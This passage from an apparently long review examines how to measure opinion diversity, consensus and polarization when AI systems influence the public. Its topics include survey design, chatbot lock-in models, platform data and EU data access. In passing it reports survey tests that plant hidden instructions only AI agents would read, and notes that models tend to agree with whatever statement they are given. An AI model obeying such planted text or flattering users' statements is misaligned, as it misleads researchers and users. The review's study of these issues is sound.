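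The oldest correction, Miller–Madow, adds (K − 1)/2N back to the estimate. It works poorly when there are many patterns. *Does Dirichlet Prior Smoothing Solve the Shannon Entropy Estimation Problem?* (2015) explains that if the number of patterns grows in proportion to the number of respondents, both the corrected and uncorrected estimates can stay wrong however large the survey gets.

The Chao–Shen estimator instead uses the number of respondents whose pattern nobody else in the sample shares. If 300 of 1,000 respondents have a unique pattern, it estimates that 30% of the population hold patterns missing from the sample. It then scales down the observed shares and gives extra weight to rare patterns. La Torre and colleagues compared 18 estimators on simulated data and found that Chao–Shen and a later, related estimator, Chao–Wang–Jost, approached the true value fastest. An older comparison,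 *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator* (2008), also put Chao–Shen in its top three.

McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, propose an estimator that had the lowest average error when possible categories outnumbered observations. They tested it on samples of ten observations, so its advantage may not carry over to a survey of 1,000. They also found that the estimators with the least bias tended to vary most from sample to sample.

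No correction works when the data are too sparse. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) applied several corrections to data from neural networks, where nearly every observation could have its own pattern. Miller–Madow gave impossible negative values, which at least made it clear that something was wrong. Chao–Shen and the others gave plausible values that were hardly better than the uncorrected ones.

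Fractionalization is much easier to estimate. On average, the sample value is (N − 1)/N times the true value, however many patterns there are, so multiplying by N/(N − 1) removes the bias. A survey of 1,000 people contains 499,500 pairs of respondents. With 1,024 equally common patterns, about 488 of those pairs would match, enough to estimate the effective number of opinions at q = 2 to within about 10%. A researcher who wants to combine many questions should consider q = 2, even though q = 1 has the theoretical advantage of splitting neatly into within-group and between-group parts.

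### The choice of answers

The consensus fraction depends heavily on how many answer options a survey offers. Suppose that 60% of people in one country agree with a statement and 40% disagree, while in a second country 55% agree and 45% disagree. Pollsters then repeat the survey with "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" as extra options. In the first country, the answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" are 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%. In the second, where few people feel strongly, they are 5%, 50%, 40% and 5%.

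| Measure | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus fraction, two answers | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Consensus fraction, four answers | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Adjusted consensus score, two answers | 20 | 10 |
| Adjusted consensus score, four answers | 12 | 47 |

The first country has more consensus with two answer options and less with four. The adjusted score, from *A new metric of consensus for Likert scales* (2018), runs from 0, when all answers are equally popular, to 100, when everyone gives the same one, whatever the number of options. This common range doesn't prevent the reversal, because it doesn't determine whether "agree" and "strongly agree" are different opinions.

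Polarization measures also depend on the distances that researchers assign to survey answers. *Hidden Distances* (2026), which studies apps that advise people how to vote, varies the gap between ordinary and "strongly" answers while keeping "agree" and "disagree" fixed. Changing the gap in this way can reverse a ranking by the Esteban–Ray index.

Suppose half of one population disagrees and half agrees. In a second population, 30% strongly disagree, 40% are neutral and 30% strongly agree. With evenly spaced answers from 0 to 1 and β = 1, P is 0.125 for the first population and 0.138 for the second. If people who strongly agree are only half a step beyond those who agree, and likewise for disagreement, the ends of the scale move to 0.125 and 0.875. P then stays at 0.125 for the first population but falls to 0.104 for the second. Variance ranks the second population higher with either spacing,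 so it is less sensitive to spacing in this case.

A measure can avoid choosing distances between answers by using only their order. *Quantifying Polarization* (2025) describes the political scientist Cees van der Eijk's coefficient of agreement, which is −1 when half the people are at each end of the scale, 0 when they are evenly spread and 1 when they all give the same answer. The coefficient still depends on the number of options, so two equal groups at neighbouring answers score 0.75 on a five-point scale and 0.89 on a ten-point scale.

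The number of survey questions can also distort estimates of polarization. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) combined answers into overall scores and used a standard statistic to test whether each country's scores formed more than one peak. Countries with fewer questions tended to look more divided, with a correlation of −0.63. With few questions, only a few scores are possible, and the gaps between them resemble gaps between camps. Adding random noise to the scores removed the gaps, but it also smoothed the scores most in countries with the fewest questions. The statistics calculated with and without noise had a correlation of only 0.08, and the study concludes that no ranking of countries on this measure is interpretable.

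### What long-running US surveys show

Asking the same questions in the same way for decades avoids many of these problems. Desmet and Wacziarg (2021), in *The Cultural Divide*, analysed GSS answers from 1972 to 2018. They measured overall diversity as fractionalization, which they explain in ProMarket. They had already used this measure with Ortuño-Ortín to compare countries.

The 2021 version of the paper found that differences between individuals had grown in recent decades, and that the gaps between religious groups and between political orientations had widened. The 2018 working version, which used 76 questions according to SMU, found some evidence of greater diversity after 1993 when averaging over all questions, but little change on many issues. It also found that differences between groups, such as religions, regions and income levels, were extremely small. On average, these differences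 shrank until the late 1990s and then grew.

Bertrand and Kamenica (2023), in *Coming Apart?*, measured cultural distance by how accurately they could guess a person's group from that person's media consumption, shopping, use of time or social attitudes. With two groups of equal size, 50% accuracy means no cultural distance and 100% means no overlap. Over four decades, social attitudes became more predictive of political ideology and income. White and non-white Americans grew somewhat more alike in their attitudes but less alike in what they bought. Men's and women's use of time grew more similar until 1995. Most other distances stayed about the same, and according to the American Economic Association's summary, the results do not support the view that US cultural divides are growing.

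Small differences between groups on each question can together make it easy to guess which group a person belongs to. Suppose that 65% of liberals and 35% of conservatives support each of eleven policies, and that answers within each group are independent. Only 9% of the variation on any question lies between the groups. But guessing "liberal" for people who support at least six of the policies, and "conservative" for everyone else, would be right about 85% of the time. Desmet and Wacziarg's finding of tiny differences and Bertrand and Kamenica's finding of growing ideological distance can therefore both be true of the same country.

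Measures of feeling have changed far more. Druckman and colleagues report an enormous rise in affective polarization, along with declining satisfaction with democracy and confidence in institutions. A modeller who measured American culture by fractionalization would find a modest rise in diversity, while one who used dislike between parties would find a dramatic change over much the same period. None of these series includes the position of a dominant source, so they can't show whether Americans moved towards one. Desmet and Wacziarg's data also end in 2018, before chatbots became common.

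Recent survey figures are harder to interpret because some people are less likely than others to take part. Druckman and colleagues note that the American National Election Studies, another long-running survey, mispredicted the 2024 presidential vote by about 5.7 points, and that Trump supporters are less likely to accept invitations to such surveys. Weighting answers by age, education and similar characteristics has not solved the problem.

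Uneven response rates can distort every measure at once. If the people at 1 in population B were only half as likely to respond as the people at 0, the sample would divide 67–33 instead of 50–50. Fractionalization would fall from 0.5 to 0.44, P would fall from 0.25 to 0.22, and the consensus fraction would rise from 0.5 to 0.67, so a drop in one side's response rate would look like growing agreement.

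### What election returns can add

Election returns count everybody who voted, including people who refuse to answer surveys. They also exist for many places and periods without good polling. In a referendum, they directly give the margin that matters in the model where an elite needs a majority. If a broadcaster recommended a yes vote, the yes share is also the source-aligned share among voters.

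Polarization is harder to estimate from returns, because a 50–50 result could come from two hostile camps or from two candidates whom voters can hardly tell apart. In *Mapping Election Polarization and Competitiveness using Election Results*, Navarrete, Macedo and colleagues (2023) try to distinguish these cases by where the votes come from. For each candidate, they take the difference between the candidate's vote share in each precinct and overall, and average it over the candidate's voters. They then add up the candidates' averages and divide by the number of candidates minus one.

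Suppose two candidates tie in a town with two precincts of equal size. If both precincts split 50–50, the score is 0. If one splits 90–10 and the other 10–90, the score is 0.8. If each votes unanimously for a different candidate, the score is 1. Navarrete and colleagues applied the method to elections in 13 countries and found that the score correlated with an existing measure of political polarization in the United States.

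However, the score measures how far apart supporters of different candidates live. If every precinct were made up of hostile neighbours, it would be 0. Navarrete and colleagues also warn that it can be compared only between elections with the same number of candidates. Election returns also reflect the choices on offer as well as opinion. If both parties moved further from the centre, people could vote as before, and no measure based on vote shares would change.

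### Finding an AI system's position

To calculate source distance for an AI system, researchers give it questions that people have answered in a survey. They either ask each question many times and count the answers, or look up the probability that the model assigns to each option. They can then compare the model's distribution of answers with the public's, for example with the Wasserstein distance.

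Two collections of questions made this approach popular in 2023. Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from Pew Research Center polls of Americans, and Durmus and colleagues built GlobalOpinionQA from international surveys. The models they tested are long out of date, and researchers have since found weaknesses in the method.

The main weakness is that a model's position can change with the wording. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format all shifted models' scores on a political questionnaire, and concluded that running a questionnaire once is not enough. Setting a model to always give its most probable answer makes it appear more consistent, but the result can then depend even more on the wording. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) reviews research with similar conclusions,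 in which the effect of language depended on the question, and models not yet trained to follow instructions gave answers too variable to interpret.

Such shifts can reverse a conclusion about alignment. For example, a model might answer 0.5 to one wording of a question and 0.75 to another, while the public's average opinion is 0.6. If a survey a year later found the public at 0.65, the public would be further from the model than before by the first wording, but closer by the second.

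Forcing a model to choose from a list creates another problem, because models, like people, may tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) therefore used both a five-point scale and open-ended answers, which are closer to what people see when they use an assistant. Open-ended answers have to be classified before they can be counted. One method in *Survey Response Generation* (2025) lets a model answer freely, then uses a second prompt to ask whether the answer expresses a preference for exactly one of the survey's options. This method can record answers that take no side, which a forced choice would hide, but classification errors affect the result.

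Another approach is more stable, but it measures how models predict people's opinions. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) gave models a person's answers to other questions and had them predict that person's answer to a new one. The predictions changed relatively little when the researchers paraphrased the questions, and the largest models were up to 95% accurate, depending on the question. But a model that predicts opinions well may still favour one side when asked for advice. The researchers caution that a model with low bias in this test may still be biased when it isn't given a person's other answers.

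A model can also match the public's answers to each question without combining them the way people do. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons ignored correlations between questions. Suppose half the public wants lower taxes and less European integration, and the other half wants neither. A model that answered each question by coin toss would match the 50–50 split on both, but half of its pairs of answers would be ones that nobody holds.

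For a study of influence, the most relevant position is the one users encounter. Researchers could estimate it by asking questions in the wordings and languages people use, and report the range of answers as well as the average.

### Why responsiveness needs panels or experiments

A single survey can't separate agreement with a source from the source's influence, and a series of surveys with different respondents each time does only slightly better. Suppose an assistant's answers become more favourable to nuclear power, and a year later its users are more favourable too. The assistant may have persuaded them, or people who already liked nuclear power may have started using the assistant.

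Surveying the same people repeatedly, in a panel, can rule out the second explanation. Suppose the assistant's position moves by 0.4. Over the same period, average opinion rises from 0.50 to 0.58 among people who used the assistant throughout and from 0.50 to 0.54 among people who never used it. The users' average rose by 0.04 more, so their responsiveness is 0.04/0.4 = 0.1. If a quarter of the population uses the assistant and it affects nobody else, responsiveness for the whole population is 0.025.

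This calculation assumes that, without the assistant, users would have changed as much as non-users. They might not have, since users may be younger or follow different news. An experiment can avoid this assumption by randomly assigning who uses the assistant or which position it takes.

Repeated surveys of different people can also miss changes in individuals' opinions. Starnini and colleagues point out that the overall distribution of opinions is often stable even though panels show individuals changing their minds frequently. But panels are less common than ordinary surveys and usually don't record whom respondents talk to, so a researcher can't tell whether a person's opinion changed because of the source or because of a friend who uses it.

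### When AI systems answer the survey

Panels and experiments still depend on people giving their own answers. If a share c of the answers in a survey come from an assistant and match its position, s, while the public's true average is m, the survey will find

measured average = (1 − c)m + cs

This has the same form as the simple model of influence, with c in place of w. If 10% of answers come from the assistant, the average moves a tenth of the way towards its position, as if everyone had given it a weight of 0.1. If the assistant's position changes, the survey average changes too, and the researcher will measure a responsiveness of 0.1 even if the assistant has never persuaded anyone. A contamination rate of 4% would produce a responsiveness of 0.04, the same as the earlier estimate for a fifth of the population having a persuasive conversation with AI.

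Researchers disagree about how common such answers are, partly because they count different things. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for AI agents on seven platforms using five tests, including typing patterns and hidden instructions that only software would read. The share of respondents who failed at least one test ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% of people who took the survey in person.

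*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covered 5,200 respondents and found far fewer. Its automated check detected agents in 11–16% of MTurk responses and at most 1% on every other platform, and the detected answers looked more like those of older bots than of language models. Prolific funded the study and built the check, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* The company has not released the check, so outside researchers can't verify it.

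The gap between the two studies may come partly from real participants who get help from a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people who pasted text or looked up answers could have failed their tests. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* used keystroke records from 928 Prolific participants in 2025 and found that about 9% had submitted text they apparently had not typed. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that people who warn of a crisis confuse this kind of help with fully autonomous agents, which would have to build up a credible account history to get past a platform's checks. One of them works for Prolific and another has advised it, but the distinction is sound. The distinction matters for opinion research because chatbot help is most common on open-ended questions, and most of the measures here use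 multiple-choice answers.

Contamination can still change measured opinion. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.47 among those who failed the tests and 1.04 among those who passed. MTurk's average was well above the average among people surveyed in person, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers excluded suspected AI answers. Some of those who failed may use AI for surveys and see nothing wrong with it, so some of the excluded answers may have reflected real opinions.

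AI-written answers may also make a population look more uniform without moving it towards the assistant's own position, because users can tell a model to play a particular kind of person. In *ChatGPT vs Social Surveys* (2024), GPT agents playing survey respondents matched the most common human answer on all four questions about gender, but the agents were nearly unanimous. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, also warn that AI-written answers vary less than human ones and can hide the true distribution. If the most popular answer had 40% support and AI agents supplied a tenth of the responses, all giving that answer, the measured consensus fraction would rise from 0.40 to 0.46.

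Face-to-face interviews offer the best protection against AI-written answers. Druckman and colleagues consider such answers virtually impossible in them, and the GSS and the American National Election Studies still conduct some of their interviews this way. Researchers can compare how online and face-to-face responses change over time. If opinion moves towards an assistant's position online but not in face-to-face interviews, AI-written answers are a more likely explanation than persuasion. Comparing the two averages in a single year would be misleading, since people may answer an interviewer differently from a web page.

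## Can platform data estimate these measures?

Social media sites and chatbots record what people post, share and ask, so researchers can follow millions of users from day to day without surveying them. But the records only show what people did on a platform. Researchers have to infer what users believe, which is easier for some measures than for others.

### How trust can fix a false belief

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) used chatbot records to test whether AI is narrowing the range of people's ideas. The concern is a loop in which chatbots learn from what people write and people learn from chatbots. If each side treats the other as an independent source, both will count the same evidence repeatedly.

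In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each takes a new, imperfect measurement every round. The AI also hears what all the people currently believe, and the people hear what the AI believes, but the people don't share their beliefs with one another. The AI's trust in each person is λ₁, and each person's trust in the AI is λ₂. (These λs are unrelated to publicness.) A trust of 0.1 means the listener treats a reported belief as a tenth as reliable as the speaker claims.

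If each of the N − 1 people has one unit of confidence, the AI collects (N − 1)λ₁ units in total, and each person then takes back a fraction λ₂ of that, which is (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. With 100 people and both trusts at 0.09, one unit becomes 0.81 after one trip around the loop and 0.66 after two. The recycled evidence fades, and new measurements eventually correct any mistake. With both trusts at 0.11, one unit becomes 1.21 and then 1.46. Old evidence now grows faster than new evidence arrives, so the group becomes ever more certain of a value that depends mostly on its earliest measurements.

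Qiu and colleagues prove that the group reaches the truth if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is 1 or less, and has no chance of doing so if it is more than 1. They call the second outcome lock-in.

In a population of a million, the condition requires trusts of only just over 0.001, but Qiu and colleagues point out that trust in each individual tends to shrink as a group grows. If the AI gave the whole population a total weight of 2, divided equally, λ₂ would have to exceed 0.5 whether there were a hundred people or a hundred million. The proof also counts any value other than the exact truth as a "false" belief. Much of the error in 100 people's early measurements would cancel out, so the group might settle quite close to the right answer.

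People all converge on the truth below the threshold and on the same mistake above it. Trust determines which outcome occurs. Diversity disappears in both cases, which matters for the choice of a cultural measure because falling diversity is at most an early sign of lock-in and could equally be a sign of learning.

The model also shows why λ₂ differs from w, the weight on the source in the simple model of influence. Above the threshold, the AI's confidence grows so much faster than any person's that w approaches 1, even if λ₂ stays at 0.11.

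### One hundred simulated people and an authority

Qiu and colleagues then ran a simulation with written opinions instead of numbers. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people and an authority they consulted. The simulated people held opinions on one of four questions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the authority issued a summary of all the opinions, and the simulated people revised their views according to how much the researchers had told them to trust the authority. A larger model scored every opinion from 0 to 1, with an extreme position at each end.

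Entropy fell on all four questions, and opinion settled near 0.1 or 0.9. One question was whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had betrayed her ideals by not retiring. Opinions on it started in two camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds almost all were close to 0.9.

Feedback alone doesn't explain why the group moved to an extreme, because in the simple model of influence, a source that always repeats the public's average opinion leaves that average unchanged. The drift probably came from how the language model summarised and revised opinions. The same model did both, so any bias it had would have acted twice in each round. Real people might have resisted the drift, and they would also have come across new evidence, which Qiu and colleagues want to include in future simulations.

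### What people typed into ChatGPT

Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between real users and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The conversations came from 167,062 people who used a separate website over about a year. The researchers used language models to extract about 5.4 million concepts, then arranged them in a hierarchy from specific concepts to broad subjects. Their main analysis covers the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

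They measured how varied the concepts were with a new formula:

lineage diversity = 1 − log(average of T/t) / log T

T is the number of concepts in the whole tree, and t is the number in the smallest branch containing two randomly drawn concepts. If the tree has a million concepts and the smallest branch containing each pair has 1,000, then T/t is 1,000 and lineage diversity is 0.5. Lineage diversity is 1 if the two concepts in every pair are unrelated and 0 if they are identical.

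Unlike entropy, lineage diversity accounts for how similar the concepts are. But a few exact repeats can lower it greatly, because the formula averages T/t before taking the logarithm. If 1% of pairs are identical and the rest are unrelated, lineage diversity is 0.33, while fractionalization is 0.99.

A program that sends the same request thousands of times could look like a collapse in human diversity. Qiu and colleagues removed 97,809 conversations, about 12% of the total, because they shared an opening with many others and probably came from automated use. When they put these conversations back, the evidence for falling diversity became stronger.

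Qiu and colleagues looked for a feedback loop using a regression kink design, which tests whether a trend changes slope at a known date. If diversity falls by one point per month before the website switches to a new version of GPT and by three points per month afterwards, the slope has changed by −2. Gradual changes, such as a shift in the mix of users, should not produce a sudden bend on that date. Qiu and colleagues expected a downward bend at each switch because the new version had learned from more recent human data.

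The results were mixed. The main diversity measure bent downwards at all three switches in the data. The other diversity measures broadly confirmed this for two switches but were ambiguous for the third. Over the whole period, the diversity of value-related concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5.

Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for differences between individuals. All six of their measures fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. The fall in the main measure was just short of significance (p = 0.07).

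A new version might also change what people ask because it is better at some tasks, and the kink design can't separate that effect from a feedback loop. Qiu and colleagues call the findings early-stage evidence.

A larger problem with using lineage diversity to measure opinion is that it reflects which subjects people raise, not what they think about them. If a whole population began to talk mostly about abortion and split into two hostile camps, lineage diversity would fall while polarization rose. The WildChat analysis also doesn't estimate λ₁ or λ₂, which determine the outcome in the model. Qiu and colleagues suggest that outside researchers could run experiments with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers, which would come much closer to measuring trust.

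### Polarization in networks and posts

Researchers can estimate social media users' political positions from whose posts they share. Morales, Borondo and colleagues did this in *Measuring Political Polarization* (2015), using more than 16 million Twitter messages about Hugo Chávez, the late Venezuelan president. They started with an elite of 0.02% of users, mainly politicians, journalists and media organisations with known loyalties. They scored government supporters in this elite −1 and opposition supporters +1. Everyone else got the average score of the accounts they retweeted, and the researchers repeated the calculation until the scores settled. For example, someone who retweeted three government politicians and one opposition politician would score −0.5.

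Their polarization index is

μ = (1 − ΔA) × d

where ΔA is the difference between the two sides' shares of users, and d is the distance between the sides' average scores, divided by 2 so that its maximum is 1. If 80% of users are at one extreme and 20% at the other, ΔA is 0.6, d is 1 and μ is 0.4. An even split between the extremes gives 1.

In the month before Chávez's death, the two sides were far apart but opposition supporters dominated the conversation, so μ averaged just under 0.4. On the day the government announced his death, μ fell to about 0.25. It later rose to about 0.9, after the government side's new leader joined Twitter.

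The index fell because different people were tweeting, so the fall isn't evidence of national unity. People all over the world had joined the conversation, and only about 20% of those tweeting that day were in Venezuela, compared with more than 80% on a typical day. Morales and colleagues did find that where each side's supporters tweeted in Caracas closely matched the city's political and economic geography. This supports their division of users into camps, but not their estimate of how far apart the camps' opinions were.

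Many later studies use an algorithm to find the camps instead of starting from a known elite. The algorithm divides the network into two groups with as few links between them as possible, and the researchers then calculate how separate the groups are. But such an algorithm will find two groups in almost any network. In *Separating Polarization from Noise*, Salloum, Chen and Kivelä (2021) tested eight polarization scores and found that all could be high even when the links were random.

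Comparing raw polarization scores can be misleading. One popular score runs from about 0, when information passes easily between the groups, to 1, when it stays inside them. A Twitter conversation about a British election debate scored 0.57, and one about transgender law in Finland scored 0.68. Salloum and colleagues then shuffled the links at random, keeping each user's number of links the same. The shuffled British network scored 0.27 on average, and the shuffled Finnish one 0.74. The Finnish conversation had looked more polarized than the British one, but it was slightly less divided than chance would produce.

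They correct each score by subtracting the average score of the shuffled networks, which gives 0.30 for the British conversation and −0.06 for the Finnish one. They tested this method on 203 Twitter networks that researchers had labelled as polarized or not, mostly after reading samples of the tweets. On a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect classification, the performance of the uncorrected scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.53. The correction improved performance by 38% to 220%, and every corrected score classified the networks better than the best uncorrected one. Morales and colleagues' index, one of the eight scores, improved but remained among the weakest.

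Without the correction, sparse networks tend to look more polarized. If a platform started giving researchers a smaller sample of its links, measured polarization could rise even though users' behavior had not changed.

Even a corrected score can't replace the Esteban–Ray index (P), because it doesn't measure the distance between opinions. Fans of two football clubs might rarely retweet each other and still agree about taxes. Posts can supply some of the missing information. Salloum and colleagues looked for opposing views, attacks on opponents and "us-versus-them" language when they labelled their networks. To calculate P, a researcher would also have to place each person's posts on a scale, with the same uncertainty about distances that affects survey answers.

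### Speaking like a chatbot

Chatbots use some words unusually often, which may make alignment with an AI system easier to detect. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that such words had become more common in the abstracts of machine learning papers and in conference talks. But an author can paste a chatbot's words into a paper or read them from a script without adopting them.

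Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, avoided this problem by studying unscripted conversation in 824,634 podcast episodes. For each word that ChatGPT favoured, they estimated how often people would have used it without ChatGPT, based on other words that had followed a similar trend before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above this estimate within 18 months. It rose by roughly 30% in education and business podcasts but not in sports podcasts.

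Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two interchangeable words, such as "mug" or "cup". After a three-minute break, participants described new pictures without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Of the participants, 97% hadn't noticed anything unusual about the chatbot's vocabulary.

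Changing the chatbot's choice of word changed people's use of that word by about 36 percentage points, which is a source responsiveness of 0.36. The earlier estimate for a persuasive political conversation was a weight of about 0.2. The experiments are too different to compare closely, but people may well change their words more easily than their opinions, since they give up nothing by using a different word.

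Later studies broadly support a change in vocabulary but don't settle its cause. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek's *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) examined 22.1 million words from science and technology podcasts. After 2022, 14 of 20 AI-associated words became more common, five of them significantly, and six became less common. Anderson and colleagues left open whether AI had caused the overall rise. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compared news writing from 2020–2021 and 2023–2024. AI-associated words became 15.1% more common on average, though they rose in only 26 of the 34 languages, while similar words fell by 4.5%. Some of the increase may come from journalists using AI to draft articles.

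None of this is good evidence of shared opinion. Two people can both "delve" into immigration policy and reach opposite conclusions. A researcher who treated "delve" as a sign of agreement with ChatGPT would also misread the word's later decline as the public turning against ChatGPT's views. From mid-2024, people used "delve" less, and in most podcast categories its use eventually fell below the level expected without ChatGPT. By then the word had become a well-known sign of AI writing, and newer OpenAI models used it less.

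Vocabulary is more useful for tracing exposure. If harmless wording typical of one AI system spreads into ordinary speech, the system's output is reaching people, perhaps including some who never use the system.

### Who and what the data leave out

Most platform research covers only people who post. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports on a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, about how little researchers know about users outside a "highly active and visible subset".

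Estimates based on posts can be badly wrong when many users are silent. Suppose 10% of a platform's users post about an issue, half of them at 0 and half at 1, while the other 90% say nothing and are all at 0.5. A researcher who sees only the posts would measure the same polarization as in population B.

| Measure | People who post | All users |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion entropy (bits) | 1 | 0.57 |
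| Consensus fraction, S | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Esteban–Ray index, P (β = 1) | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Average opinion | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average survives in this example only because the people who post are evenly divided.

Migration between services causes a different error. If everyone at 0 in population B left for a rival platform, each platform would show perfect consensus, although the population was as divided as before. If the first platform's owner were at 1, the source-aligned share on that platform would also rise from 0.5 to 1 without any persuasion. The same error can occur with chatbots. Qiu and colleagues considered whether people switching to rival AI companies could explain their results, but thought it unlikely because the rivals' releases had not coincided with the GPT updates.

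Automated accounts add opinions that no person holds, and AI-written posts make it harder to tell what the people behind real accounts think. Anderson and colleagues studied speech because, they argue, researchers can no longer assume that a human wrote a given text. AI-written posts can distort the measures just as AI-written survey answers do, but researchers using platform data have no equivalent of the face-to-face interview to check their results against.

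### Access under the Digital Services Act

Researchers have also lost much of their access to platform data. Boutopoulou (2026) notes in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that X, formerly Twitter, ended free access for academic researchers in 2023 and that Meta closed its research tool CrowdTangle in 2024. These changes have made studies like the Venezuelan one much harder to repeat.

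The European Union's Digital Services Act is meant to restore some access. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that at least 45 million people in the EU use each month. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two routes. Researchers can ask a company directly for public data, such as public posts. For data the company keeps private, a national regulator must first vet the researchers and their project. Both routes are only for research on "systemic risks" in the EU. Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026) lists harm to civic debate and elections among those risks, so a study of political influence could qualify.

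The European Commission has enforced its rules on researchers' access to public data against X. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the Commission ruled that platforms can't use prices to restrict research and can't ban researchers from collecting public data automatically. Tech Policy Press' *What the X fine reveals about data access* adds that platforms can't refuse researchers public data just because they aren't affiliated with an institution.

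The private route has so far produced very little. Goanta and Iamnitchi applied for TikTok data on the day the system opened in October 2025, to study paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election (*If at first you don't succeed*, 2026). The Irish regulator rejected the application in February 2026 because it failed five of the seven criteria. They could not prove that they were university researchers because some documents were in the wrong language. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026) and had approved none by the time of Weller's talk in mid-September.

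In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the Digital Services Act's list of very large search engines, and Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act* gives the end of December as the deadline for compliance. Researchers could then ask OpenAI for records of the answers each user received. These would show whether ChatGPT tailors its views to each user. But Bruns notes that researchers must apply separately for each platform, which will make it hard to follow people who move between platforms.

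### How the measures compare

| Measure | What platform data can provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, fractionalization and consensus fraction | Frequent counts of the topics or views that people express | Silent users, repeated posts, and topics that reveal no opinion |
| Esteban–Ray index | Camps inferred from sharing, and rough distances inferred from posts | Active users may be more extreme, and distances are uncertain |
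| Network polarization scores | Separation between camps, after correction for chance | No information about how far apart opinions are |
| Source-aligned share and source distance | What the source actually told its users | Most users never state their own position |
| Source responsiveness | Who saw what, and when the source changed | Companies hold the records, and a change in the source may coincide with other events |

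For diversity and consensus, platform data are usually worse than a good survey. The enormous number of users reduces random error but doesn't make up for the absence of people who never post. Platform data are a little better for polarization, because they show who interacts with whom, which surveys rarely do.

Platform data would help most with estimating source responsiveness. Platforms constantly test new features on some users and not others, and according to Bruns, researchers have asked for the data from these tests. If a company assigns users to the versions at random, its test can provide the unrelated variation in exposure that economists had to find in television signals and channel numbers. Researchers would still need to match the records with users' opinions. They could survey the same users before and after the change, as in the experiment with X's feed, or invite survey respondents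 to donate their chatbot histories.

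## Is one number enough for a model that couples culture to politics and the economy?

A single number can represent culture in a coupled model if its current value predicts its next value, a property called closure, and if it contains all the information about culture that the equations for politics and the economy use. Some numbers meet only one of these conditions.

### Closure in a simple model

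Suppose that each person's opinion, x, moves towards the population's average, m, at rate κ and towards a source at s at rate w:

change in x per unit of time = κ(m − x) + w(s − x)

Here w is a speed, whereas in the earlier model of influence it was the source's share in a person's final opinion. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) describes a more general model by Taylor, with several sources and a separate "persuasibility constant" for each person and source.

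Averaging the equation over the whole population removes the first term, because deviations above and below m cancel out. The average therefore moves at w(s − m). If the source stays where it is, the gap between the average and the source, g = m − s, shrinks at rate w:

change in g per unit of time = −wg

Both pulls bring people closer together, so each person's deviation from the average shrinks at rate κ + w. Variance, V, is the average squared deviation, and squares shrink at twice the rate:

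change in V per unit of time = −2(κ + w)V

The two equations contain only g, V and constants, so the pair is closed. Squared source distance, V + g², isn't closed on its own unless κ is zero, because the variance shrinks faster than the squared gap.

For example, let κ = 0.4 and w = 0.1, and put the source at 0.5. Squared source distance starts at 0.25 both in population B, where half the people are at 0 and half at 1, and in population D, where everyone is at 1. In B all of it is variance, and in D all of it is gap. It initially falls at a rate of 0.25 per unit of time in B but only 0.05 in D. After one unit of time it is 0.09 in B and 0.20 in D, and a modeller who had recorded only the starting value couldn't have predicted either result.

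Even a closed measure may not show who is in control. If the source also moves towards the public's average, at rate u, the gap shrinks at rate w + u and is still a closed measure. It shrinks equally fast whether the public is adopting the source's view (w = 0.1, u = 0) or the source is following the public (w = 0, u = 0.1). The model therefore needs both rates, and if w rises as people come to rely on AI, it also needs an equation for w.

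### When the average and variance are not enough

Suppose people vote yes if their opinion is above 0.5. In population Y, 20% are at 0.05 and 80% at 0.55. In population N, 80% are at 0.35 and 20% at 0.85. The two populations have the same average and variance, but most people vote yes in Y and no in N. The table adds a source at 1, with w = 0.1.

| | Population Y | Population N |
|---|---|---|
| Average opinion | 0.45 | 0.45 |
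| Variance | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Share voting yes | 80% | 20% |
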